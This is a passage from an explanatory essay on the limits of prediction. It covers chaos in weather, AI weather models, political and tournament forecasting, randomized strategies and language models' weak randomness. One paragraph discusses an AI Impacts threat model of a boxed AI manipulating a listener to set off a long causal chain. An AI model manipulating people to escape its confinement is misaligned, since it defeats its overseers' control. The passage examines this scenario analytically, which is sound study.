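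Whether the total is finite depends on how the energy of the flow is divided among eddies of different sizes. The times shrink as in the example if the energy falls off as *k*^(−5/3), where *k* is the number of eddies that fit into a given distance. If it falls off as *k*^(−3), each halving adds the same amount of time and there is no limit. The atmosphere is close to the *k*^(−3) pattern at scales above about 400 km and to the *k*^(−5/3) pattern below that. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it used the *k*^(−5/3) pattern for large weather systems as well. This is a good reason to distrust his numbers, but small eddies still follow the pattern his argument requires.

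Lorenz (1975) himself pointed out that the theory does not specify the rate of decay. The familiar two-week figure comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, based on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days.

Nobody can run the same weather twice, so the best evidence comes from simulations. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig ran a physics-based model called ICON with starting errors from today's typical size down to a thousandth of it. Reducing the errors to about a tenth of today's size extended the horizon steadily, as in the simple formula. Further reductions added less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. That number depends on how much error one tolerates, and the runs all started from one date and used grid cells at least 20 km wide. Falko Judt's simulations, which used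 a finer grid, gave about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Some researchers disagree. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues from the equations for idealised two-dimensional flow that interactions among many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable. Durran and Gingrich (2014) concluded that errors in the large scales, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest, may often limit forecasts. Theory and simulation strongly support a finite limit, but nobody has demonstrated it in the real atmosphere, and it could be nearer three weeks than two.

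### AI forecasts and the 30-day experiment

Today's forecasts have not reached this limit. The limit is caused by the butterfly effect, the very fast growth of tiny errors, but errors in measuring the atmosphere are still so large that this effect hardly matters, according to Eos' *AI Meets Its Match*. Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from normal have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI forecasts are useful for about nine days by that standard.

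*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models rival physics-based ones up to about two weeks ahead, and up to about a month when researchers score the models' probability forecasts. A model with skill a month ahead can improve on the historical odds of a warm week, but it cannot predict which day it will rain. AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which are missing from their training data.

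Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, reported much longer horizons. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the weather six hours ahead and uses each prediction as the input for the next. They ran it from the recorded weather on a date in 2020, compared its forecast with what happened, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They made those changes and repeated the process hundreds of times. Over 732 starting times, the adjusted states cut the error in ten-day forecasts by an average of 86%. In 61 cases where they adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and had detectable skill until day 33.

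The adjustments used the later weather, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Someone who had filmed 20 bounces of a pinball could likewise find a starting position, specified more finely than the width of a proton, that reproduced them all in a simulation, but they would be no better at predicting the next ball.

Vonich and Hakim accept that nobody can yet find such starting states in advance. But they argue that starting states whose forecasts follow the real weather for a month should not exist at all if small errors ruin every forecast within two weeks. They suggest that errors in small eddies may only weakly affect large weather systems.

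Critics doubt that AI models are suitable for testing this. Selz and Craig gave six of them starting errors a thousandth of the normal size, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Two, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, behaved as if better measurement could extend forecasts forever. Some of the others showed a limit, but it came from numerical noise. In two models, that noise disappeared when the researchers switched from a graphics chip to an ordinary processor. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that four models designed to give probabilities spread errors to larger scales but poorly reproduced the fast early growth of small errors.

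By contrast, *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) found that errors in typhoon tracks grew in much the same way in an AI model and a physics-based one. However, the researchers chose error patterns that grow strongly over several days, so the agreement does not show that AI models handle tiny errors correctly.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. The models learn a smoother atmosphere in which errors grow slowly, and this may also be why they forecast so well. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and shows no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps shows something like it, but its forecasts are useful for only two days. The researchers also trained a model to run the weather backwards, and its results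 were useful 6.5 days into the past. In real air this should be practically impossible, for the same reason that nobody can work out a sugar cube's shape after it has dissolved.

Vonich and Hakim matched their forecasts to real weather, not to another run of the same model. That match is good evidence only if their adjustments corrected mistakes in the starting state, and they may instead have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, the error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could not use all of the adjusted data, which may explain part of the difference.

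Vonich and Hakim's follow-up in November 2026, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, strengthened the doubt. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the later weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. In another test, they kept only the changes to the starting state that also helped Pangu-Weather, and these improved GraphCast's forecasts by just 31%. They are now less sure that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit, and ask, "Where does meaningful shadowing end and overfitting begin?" Shadowing here means following the real weather, and overfitting means matching one stretch of it in a way that would not work for others. Two weeks or a little more is still the best estimate of how far ahead anyone could forecast a particular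 day's weather.

### Chaos and quantum chance

A chaotic system can be completely deterministic. In classical physics, a pinball's exact starting position and velocity determine where it ends up, but a forecaster knows only the first few digits of each. On the standard view of quantum mechanics, no earlier fact determines when a radioactive atom will decay, so measuring more precisely would not help predict the moment of decay. Some physicists prefer theories in which hidden facts do determine the outcome, but in the best-known of these, nobody can learn enough about those facts to predict it any better.

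Chaos can magnify quantum uncertainty until it is visible. In an appendix, Heninger treats the pinball as a quantum object, with a wave function that gives the probability of finding it in each place. The wave function spreads at the same rate as an ordinary error and eventually covers the whole table. Solving the equations perfectly would still give only probabilities for the ball's position.

Heninger thinks that this happens after about a dozen bounces, because he takes Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to rule out placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. The principle's limit is much finer for such a heavy object, about 10^−17 metres for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, though heat and rough surfaces would limit the precision long before that. His conclusion hardly changes, because a precision ten million times finer than an atom adds only ten bounces.

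### Steering what nobody can forecast

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos would keep even a superintelligence from being omniscient, but they accept that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable. For example, a forecaster can estimate how many wet days next July will have without knowing which days will be wet. They also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate, but they consider it an open question whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

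Heninger goes further in his pinball article, claiming that without prediction "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well". Commenters on the LessWrong version, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, replied that this does not follow, and that experts can keep a ball in play for days. Heninger also notes that good players catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable.

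An agent can also correct errors as they arise. Suppose a machine could locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. The error would grow to about half a millimetre before the next measurement and nudge reduced it again. The machine could continue this indefinitely without needing to forecast more than one bounce ahead.

One commenter argues that fast reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another. Experimental fusion reactors use fast but fairly simple controllers to confine plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. A rigid pendulum will balance upside down without any measurement if its pivot vibrates fast enough. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* quotes a line it attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann, "What we cannot predict, we shall control". It adds that the argument from chaos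 would wrongly imply that humans cannot plan, since they live in a chaotic world too.

The commenters are right about pinball, but control usually requires fresh measurements and a way to act on them before the errors get too large. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes stories in which an AI shut in a box starts a long chain of events by saying something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice. If the AI cannot watch the chain or intervene in it, its errors may grow at every step. Stopping a hurricane with a small push months in advance, as one commenter suggests, would be difficult for a similar reason. The effect of the push would be lost among the effects of unmeasured gusts, which grow just as fast.

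Control also works only on outcomes that haven't happened yet. A machine that can steer a pinball can control where it goes next, but that doesn't help it find out where someone else's ball landed yesterday.

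## Predicting political events and private intentions

People often hide what they want. In a dictatorship, most of the population may be hiding the same wish, and the economist Timur Kuran thinks this is why revolutions surprise nearly everyone, including the people who take part in them.

### Hidden thresholds

A few months before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, Kuran argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people who dislike their government tend to keep quiet while the opposition looks weak. The government can then seem unshakeable even when most people want it gone, and a slight rise in visible opposition may bring it down.

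His 1991 article *Now out of Never* applies this to Eastern Europe, with an example of ten people. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person will join. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first person protests alone, because everyone else needs at least two others to be protesting. Then an official is rude to the second person, whose threshold drops from 2 to 1. The second joins the first, two protesters are enough for the third to join, three are enough for the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

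Now change one number, so that the third person's threshold is 3 instead of 2:

| Thresholds | Protesters at first | Protesters after the second threshold drops to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, **2**, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0, 2, **3**, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 | 2 |

Before the insult, an observer of either group sees one protester and nine quiet people. The same insult then causes a revolution in one group and almost nothing in the other. The observer could not have told the groups apart by thinking harder, and neither could the ten people in each group, since each person knows at most their own threshold.

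*What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) observes that one event can have little effect while an identical one sets off an uprising. In March 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, set himself on fire after a dispute with officials, and little followed. Mohamed Bouazizi did the same in another town that December. His death set off uprisings across the Arab world, and Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* gives it as a later case of Kuran's theory. The two cases were not quite identical, because people filmed the protests that followed Bouazizi's act and the videos spread.

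Four months after the Berlin Wall opened, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. 5% said yes, and 76% said it had completely surprised them. Kuran's model implies such surprise, but the model is hard to refute because anyone can choose thresholds afterwards that fit whatever happened.

### Undecided people and forecasts that change events

On the morning of 9 November 1989, there was no hidden fact about anyone's intentions that would have revealed when the Berlin Wall would open. The Soviet Politburo did not discuss Germany that day, according to The New York Review of Books. The East German government planned to let people apply for exit visas from the next day. That evening its spokesman, Günter Schabowski, who had not read his notes properly, told reporters that the new rules applied immediately. Crowds went to the crossings, and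 at about 11:30 pm Harald Jäger, an officer at one of them who could not get clear orders, opened the gate, which he could not have predicted that morning.

Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose a candidate's supporters are less likely to vote when victory looks safe, so that publishing a probability *p* of winning makes the real chance 0.9 − 0.4*p*. Publishing 90% would lower the real chance to 54%. The forecaster can instead find a number that will still be right after publication by solving *p* = 0.9 − 0.4*p*, which gives about 64%.

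In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecast can remain accurate after it is published whenever people's response changes smoothly with the forecast. If the response jumps, there may be no such forecast. For example, a general who attacks only when the published chance of an attack is below 50% makes every published forecast wrong. A forecaster can avoid this problem by keeping the forecast private. But to find such a forecast for an election, the forecaster needs to know how voters react to it, and has to get that information from somewhere.

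Harford (2026) points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that people often make predictions to shape events. The American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine were partly an attempt to do this, and if they had prevented the invasion, they would have looked like false alarms.

### How well people forecast politics

From the 1980s until 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. The experts would have scored better by giving each answer a one-in-three chance every time. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

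The experts in this study beat random guessing most easily on questions about the next year, and their accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years out. People remember the study for Tetlock's joke comparing the experts with dart-throwing chimpanzees, which leaves out this effect of time.

Tetlock then looked for people who could do better. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament with about 500 questions, most of them about events less than a year away. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of several thousand volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, which won easily. The top 2% of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other volunteers were about events 100 days away. Skill considerably extended how far ahead people could make useful forecasts,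 but accuracy still declined for more distant events.

A newspaper columnist reported that the superforecasters had also beaten intelligence analysts with access to classified material by about 30%. This is weak evidence that secrets matter little for political forecasting. A 2022 review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin traced much of the gap to a better method of pooling forecasts. The tournament's questions also covered world news in general, and there is no reason to think spies had the answers to most of them.

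Subject knowledge has not given experts much of an advantage over superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to make forecasts. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 shorter-range questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both did badly on AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

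### Predicting the lives of 4,242 families

These forecasters may have had too little data about the people involved. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict ordinary lives from extensive data. An earlier study had followed 4,242 American families since a child's birth around 2000, and had collected 12,942 variables for each family by the time the child was nine. In 2017 Matthew Salganik and colleagues invited other researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the parent had lost a job. The competitors saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest.

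The organisers scored entries by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every family the average. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best *R*² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth, as you would expect if every team had found the same weak patterns and the data contained little else.

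People disagree about the reason. The surveys may have missed important facts, such as help with homework from a neighbour. Or about 2,100 families may be too few to learn from when there are six times as many variables. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has suggested that this problem may never go away, because even eight billion people might be too few to reveal all the patterns in human lives. A third possibility is chance. A child may do badly because of a car accident at 14, which no survey at age nine could have recorded.

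Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that all of these contribute, so researchers should expect poor predictions even with large datasets and complex methods. More data does help predict some outcomes. In 2023 a Danish team trained a model on government records of about six million people and used it to predict which members of a group aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Its predictions were right 78% of the time in a sample where half had died. But early deaths often follow illnesses that are already on record, whereas a layoff may depend on a decision an employer won't make for another five years. A low *R*² does not show how much of the error better data could remove.

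### AI against the best human forecasters

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor think political events depend a lot on chance. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they had found serious flaws in machine-learning models that seemed to predict civil wars. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that such events have a high "irreducible error", which limits how accurate any forecast can be, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They were unsure how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which means giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen.

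Most tests of political forecasting use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an election upset a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, which asks only about the future, so no model can have read the answers. To get an index from 0 to 100, it subtracts the square root of the average Brier score from 1 and multiplies by 100. It also adjusts for how hard the questions were. Harford gives the results as they stood in the autumn of 2026:

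| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Right every time, with complete confidence | 100 |
| Superforecasters, in 2024 | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 |
| 50% on every question | 50 |

ForecastBench has two types of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated figures, such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, and market questions come from prediction websites. AI caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters still led on market questions that spring, with a Brier score of about 0.039 compared with about 0.059 for the best AI (Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026)). By July, a system from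 the start-up Cassi AI had passed them on market questions too.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The Institute itself accepts that its adjustment for different questions becomes less reliable over time, and it has promised a new human round.

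Another objection is that an AI can do well on market questions by copying the market price. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price, which pools many people's opinions, and one OpenAI model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* found that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the price and that none demonstrably beat it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a small research group, reports that superforecasters added far more information beyond the price than leading models did, but it used only one round of human forecasts.

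The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which its professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions at the same time, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus compares the pooled forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

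| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. A difference of 0.26 is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. In the Metaculus results for the spring, the bots were behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0) and ahead on numerical ones (+3.5), though there were only nine multiple-choice questions and 21 numerical ones.

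Headlines often come from smaller contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot finished third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and that in late August bots held first place and five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer cup. A cup has only about 50 questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that in a contest of that size, a perfect forecaster would lose 24% of the time to one whose forecasts contain a good deal of random error.

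The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. The forecasting prediction has not yet been falsified, since no trial so far shows AI meaningfully beating a team of trained people on fresh questions. It may well be soon, because the bots closed nearly all of a large gap with the professionals in about a year. Their present tie does little to support Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction, which is that people are already close to the limit of how well such events can be forecast. If that is right, the bots' scores should level off about where they are now, and if not, the bots should keep improving. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in July, the blogger Scott Alexander calls this a great test case and expects a good idea of the answer within a year.

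### How far accuracy is from certainty

Even if AI goes well past people, it could remain a long way from knowing what will happen. Suppose the best possible use of the available evidence gives an event a probability *q*, and a forecaster gives it *p*. The forecaster's expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Better reasoning can reduce only the last term, by bringing *p* closer to *q*. If *q* is 70%, a forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and an ideal reasoner's forecast of 70% has one of 0.21. The ideal reasoner would beat anyone in a long enough tournament, but the less likely outcome would still happen three times in ten.

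Nobody knows how large *q*(1 − *q*) is for most political questions. The superforecasters' index of 68.9 is equivalent to giving a 68.9% probability to everything that then happened, which Harford describes as a lot better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience. Part of the shortfall from 100 comes from the choice of questions, since nobody can do much better than chance at predicting whether a share price will be higher next week. Superforecasters scored six points higher than ordinary people, which shows that skill matters but doesn't show how much further forecasts could improve.

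New evidence changes *q* itself, and some of the bots' success comes from finding more of it. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, says its agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's files for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. These facts were public, but hardly any human forecaster would have looked them up. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

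The tournaments also leave out much of what a planner would want to know. Choosing between actions requires conditional forecasts, such as what a rival will do if a country imposes sanctions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to in November thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at them. He adds that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating progress in AI. In the summer they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by the end of 2026, and it did.

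Kuran's two groups show how much a forecast can depend on a single missing fact. Suppose a forecaster knows every threshold except the third person's, which is equally likely to be 2 or 3, and learns that an official has just insulted the second person. The best possible forecast of a revolution is 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the revolution happens. A forecaster who knew nothing and always said 50% would get the same score. If the third person reveals their threshold, the forecaster can get a perfect score of zero.

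## Acting at random to defeat a better predictor

Someone who wants to keep a choice secret can leave it to a coin toss at the last moment. Until the coin lands, there is no intention to discover, so knowing the person well doesn't help predict the choice. Game theorists call a plan to choose among actions at random, with fixed probabilities, a mixed strategy.

### Matching pennies and a patrol

The standard example is a game called matching pennies. Two players each put down a coin at the same moment. If the coins show the same side, the first player wins a dollar from the second, and otherwise the second wins a dollar from the first. If the second player always plays heads, or follows any pattern the first can work out, the first wins every round. But if the second player tosses the coin, each wins half the rounds on average. Even a perfect model of the second player's brain wouldn't help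 the first, because the toss decides which side shows.

The best probabilities are often unequal. Suppose a guard can cover one of two targets each night. An attacker gains 3 by hitting the first target unguarded, 1 by hitting the second unguarded, and nothing by hitting a guarded one. A predictable guard does best by always covering the first target, which concedes 1 because the attacker hits the second. Always covering the second concedes 3.

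Now suppose the guard covers the first target with probability *p*. Attacking the first gains 3(1 − *p*) on average, and attacking the second gains *p*. The guard wants the larger of these to be as small as possible, which happens when they are equal:

3(1 − *p*) = *p*, so *p* = 3/4.

The attacker then gains 0.75 on average, whichever target they choose. The guard has to get the probabilities right. Tossing a fair coin would be worse than being predictable, because the attacker could gain 1.5 on average by always going to the first target.

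This calculation already assumes that the attacker knows *p*. They may have watched the guard for years or stolen the instructions, but they still don't know tonight's draw. The attacker can also guarantee a gain of 0.75, by choosing the first target with probability 1/4, so neither side can improve on that figure. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game like this has such a figure, as long as there are two players, each has a finite number of options, and one player's gain is the other's loss. If *G*(*p*, *q*) is the attacker's average gain when the guard uses probabilities *p* and the attacker uses *q*, then

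min over *p* of max over *q* of *G*(*p*, *q*) = max over *q* of min over *p* of *G*(*p*, *q*).

On the left, the attacker knows the guard's probabilities, and on the right, the guard knows the attacker's. Since the two sides are equal, neither player does worse by revealing their probabilities.

### Two predictors cannot both predict each other

A player who could predict the opponent perfectly would not need to act at random. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved that two independent predictors cannot both predict each other perfectly. He treats a predictor as a device that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions. The device can predict something if, for every yes-or-no question about that thing, some setup guarantees a correct answer.

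Suppose Alice's and Bob's computers could each predict the other's answer. Alice sets hers up to answer "Will Bob's computer answer yes?" and Bob sets his up to answer "Will Alice's computer answer no?" If both computers are right, their answers must be both the same and opposite, which is impossible. The proof requires that neither person's choice of set-up limits the other's, but it assumes nothing about computing power or the laws of physics.

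The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* that this kind of limit had "always seemed pretty obvious" to him. The theorem is little help to the weaker side in a contest. It allows one computer to predict the other perfectly, and it allows both to be right most of the time, so someone facing a much better predictor still needs to flip the coin.

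### Airport patrols and penalty kicks

Los Angeles airport has six inbound roads and too few police officers to run checkpoints on all of them all the time, the computer scientist Milind Tambe explained in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*. Since August 2007 the police have used software called ARMOR to randomize checkpoints and dog patrols. According to *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the police commit to their probabilities first and the attacker responds, and it allows for uncertainty about what kind of attacker they face. The police can override the schedule, but doing so out of habit would make it somewhat more predictable.

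The US Federal Air Marshal Service tried similar software to choose which international flights to protect, and the Coast Guard adopted a version for patrols in Boston in 2011. Attacks are too rare for anyone to measure how many these systems have prevented.

Penalty kicks in football are much easier to study. The ball reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the moment of the kick. In 2003 the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta published an analysis of 1,417 penalties from professional matches. Kickers find it easier to shoot to one side, which for a right-footed player is usually the left. These were the percentages of kicks that scored:

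| | Goalkeeper chooses kicker's easier side | Goalkeeper chooses other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to easier side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| Kick to other side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

The method used for the guard also gives the best mix for each player. Kickers should choose their easier side 61.5% of the time and did so 60.0% of the time. Goalkeepers should choose that side 58.0% of the time and did so 57.7% of the time. Palacios-Huerta also found that players' past choices did not help predict their next ones.

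Professionals seem to be unusually good at this. In laboratory games, the average over all players often comes close to the best mix while individuals depart from it, according to Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*

### Why people and language models are easy to predict

When people make up a sequence of coin tosses, they usually switch between heads and tails too often. In 200 real tosses, the chance of getting the same side six times in a row is over 95%, but invented sequences rarely include such a run.

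Even a simple machine can exploit such habits. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built one that played matching pennies against his colleagues. It tracked what they tended to do after winning or losing, and won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds. That is only 53%, but it would almost never win that many against people who chose by tossing a coin. Aaronson later wrote a program that asks someone to choose between two keys at random, over and over, and predicts each press from what they did earlier after the same five presses. It typically guessed about 70% of the presses correctly, though one student, who said he had just used his free will, held it to about half.

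Language models have some of the same habits. When asked for random numbers, they favour 7 and avoid repeats, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026). Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested the consequences with a patrol problem. They told Google's Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, giving each server an equal chance so that an attacker could not exploit the choice. With equal chances, an attack on any server would succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate requests, each model had at least one server that it almost never chose. An attacker who noticed this would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against one model and 99.9% against two others.

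A language model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, but the weights come from training and need not match the probabilities a task calls for. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, an early version of one small model gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%. After further training to make it a useful assistant, the model gave a single digit a 66% probability.

Other tests covered a wider range of probability distributions. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for 1,000 separate samples from each of 15 distributions, and ten of the models failed on all 15. In Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues' *UnpredictaBench* (2026), no model passed more than 40% of 448 problems.

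Foster's results are from November 2026 and cover six models, not including the strongest available. When told to choose one letter with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3, the models nearly always chose the likelier letter. They also played a version of matching pennies in which one action carried a bigger prize for them, though the best mix was still half and half. With the biggest prize, they chose that action at least 95% of the time, as human subjects had done. In many replies, the models worked out the right mix but then argued for a single action. In one, a model wrote "But since I have to pick one" after noting that in theory it should flip a coin.

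The weakness is easy to fix if the model uses a random number generator. With one, the six models' average error in following stated probabilities fell from 15 to 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, however, the models could choose whether to use the generator, and one used it in only 7% of the decisions with larger prizes. An informed opponent could still gain 4% to 14% more than it should against four of the six models.

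Without a random number generator, a model can still make its choices less predictable by first writing a long jumble of characters and then calculating its choice from them. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports that this method let a model play about evenly at rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that could see all the previous moves.

### Where good randomness comes from

Computers collect randomness from small physical irregularities, such as electrical noise in a circuit or the exact timing of signals from other devices. They use it as a starting value, or seed, from which a cipher generates a long stream of numbers. If the seed has too few possible values, an opponent can list them all, as happened with the weak keys on Debian computers.

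Quantum devices are a good source of random numbers, since on the standard view nothing determines their outcomes in advance. A buyer still has to trust the device, because the manufacturer could have loaded it with a list of numbers and kept a copy. The manufacturer could then predict every number, even though the numbers would pass every statistical test.

A Bell test can rule this out. Two devices sit far enough apart that they cannot exchange signals during a round. Each gets a random question, 0 or 1, and answers 0 or 1. The devices win if their answers match, except when both questions are 1, when the answers must differ. Any answers chosen in advance fail on at least one of the four possible pairs of questions, so devices working from a list win at most 75% of rounds on average. Devices that share entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked as quantum theory predicts,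 can win about 85%. If a pair wins clearly more than 75% over many rounds, some of its answers cannot have come from a list.

The first experiment to produce certified random numbers this way, in 2010, took about a month to generate 42 bits. In 2025 the University of Colorado Boulder and NIST opened a public service called CURBy that publishes 512 bits at a time. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) describes the experiment behind it, which succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts over its first 40 days. Public random numbers are useful for choosing a jury or selecting tax returns to audit, but a guard needs a private source because the attacker can read a public one.

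*Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (Liu et al., 2025) describes another method, which uses a quantum computer over the internet. The user sends it randomly generated problems, requires quick answers, and then checks a sample of them on conventional supercomputers. The experiment used a 56-qubit machine and certified 71,313 bits of randomness. The method assumes that no ordinary computer could have produced equally good answers in time. A much better algorithm could undermine that assumption, whereas a Bell test doesn't depend on an opponent's computing power.

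Colbeck and Renner (2010), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, argue that no deeper theory could predict the outcomes better than quantum theory does, provided that experimenters can choose their measurements freely. The deeper theory's predictions must also agree with the observed statistics, as *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) explains. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) objects that Colbeck and Renner never make clear what counts as an "extension" or a predictive advantage. The free-choice assumption also cannot be fully tested, because whatever fixed the outcomes might have fixed the experimenters' choices too. Still, nobody has found a way to improve on quantum theory's predictions of such outcomes.

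### Hidden submarines and missile launchers

A country that could find all of its rival's nuclear weapons might destroy them before the rival could fire back. Missile submarines and Russia's and China's mobile land-based launchers prevent this by moving unpredictably.

After a day, a submarine travelling at five knots could be anywhere within 222 km of its last known position, an area of about 155,000 square kilometres. After a week in open water, the area is 49 times as large. American missile submarines have access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and Stefanick (2025) expects that searching for them would be enormously expensive and might well fail.

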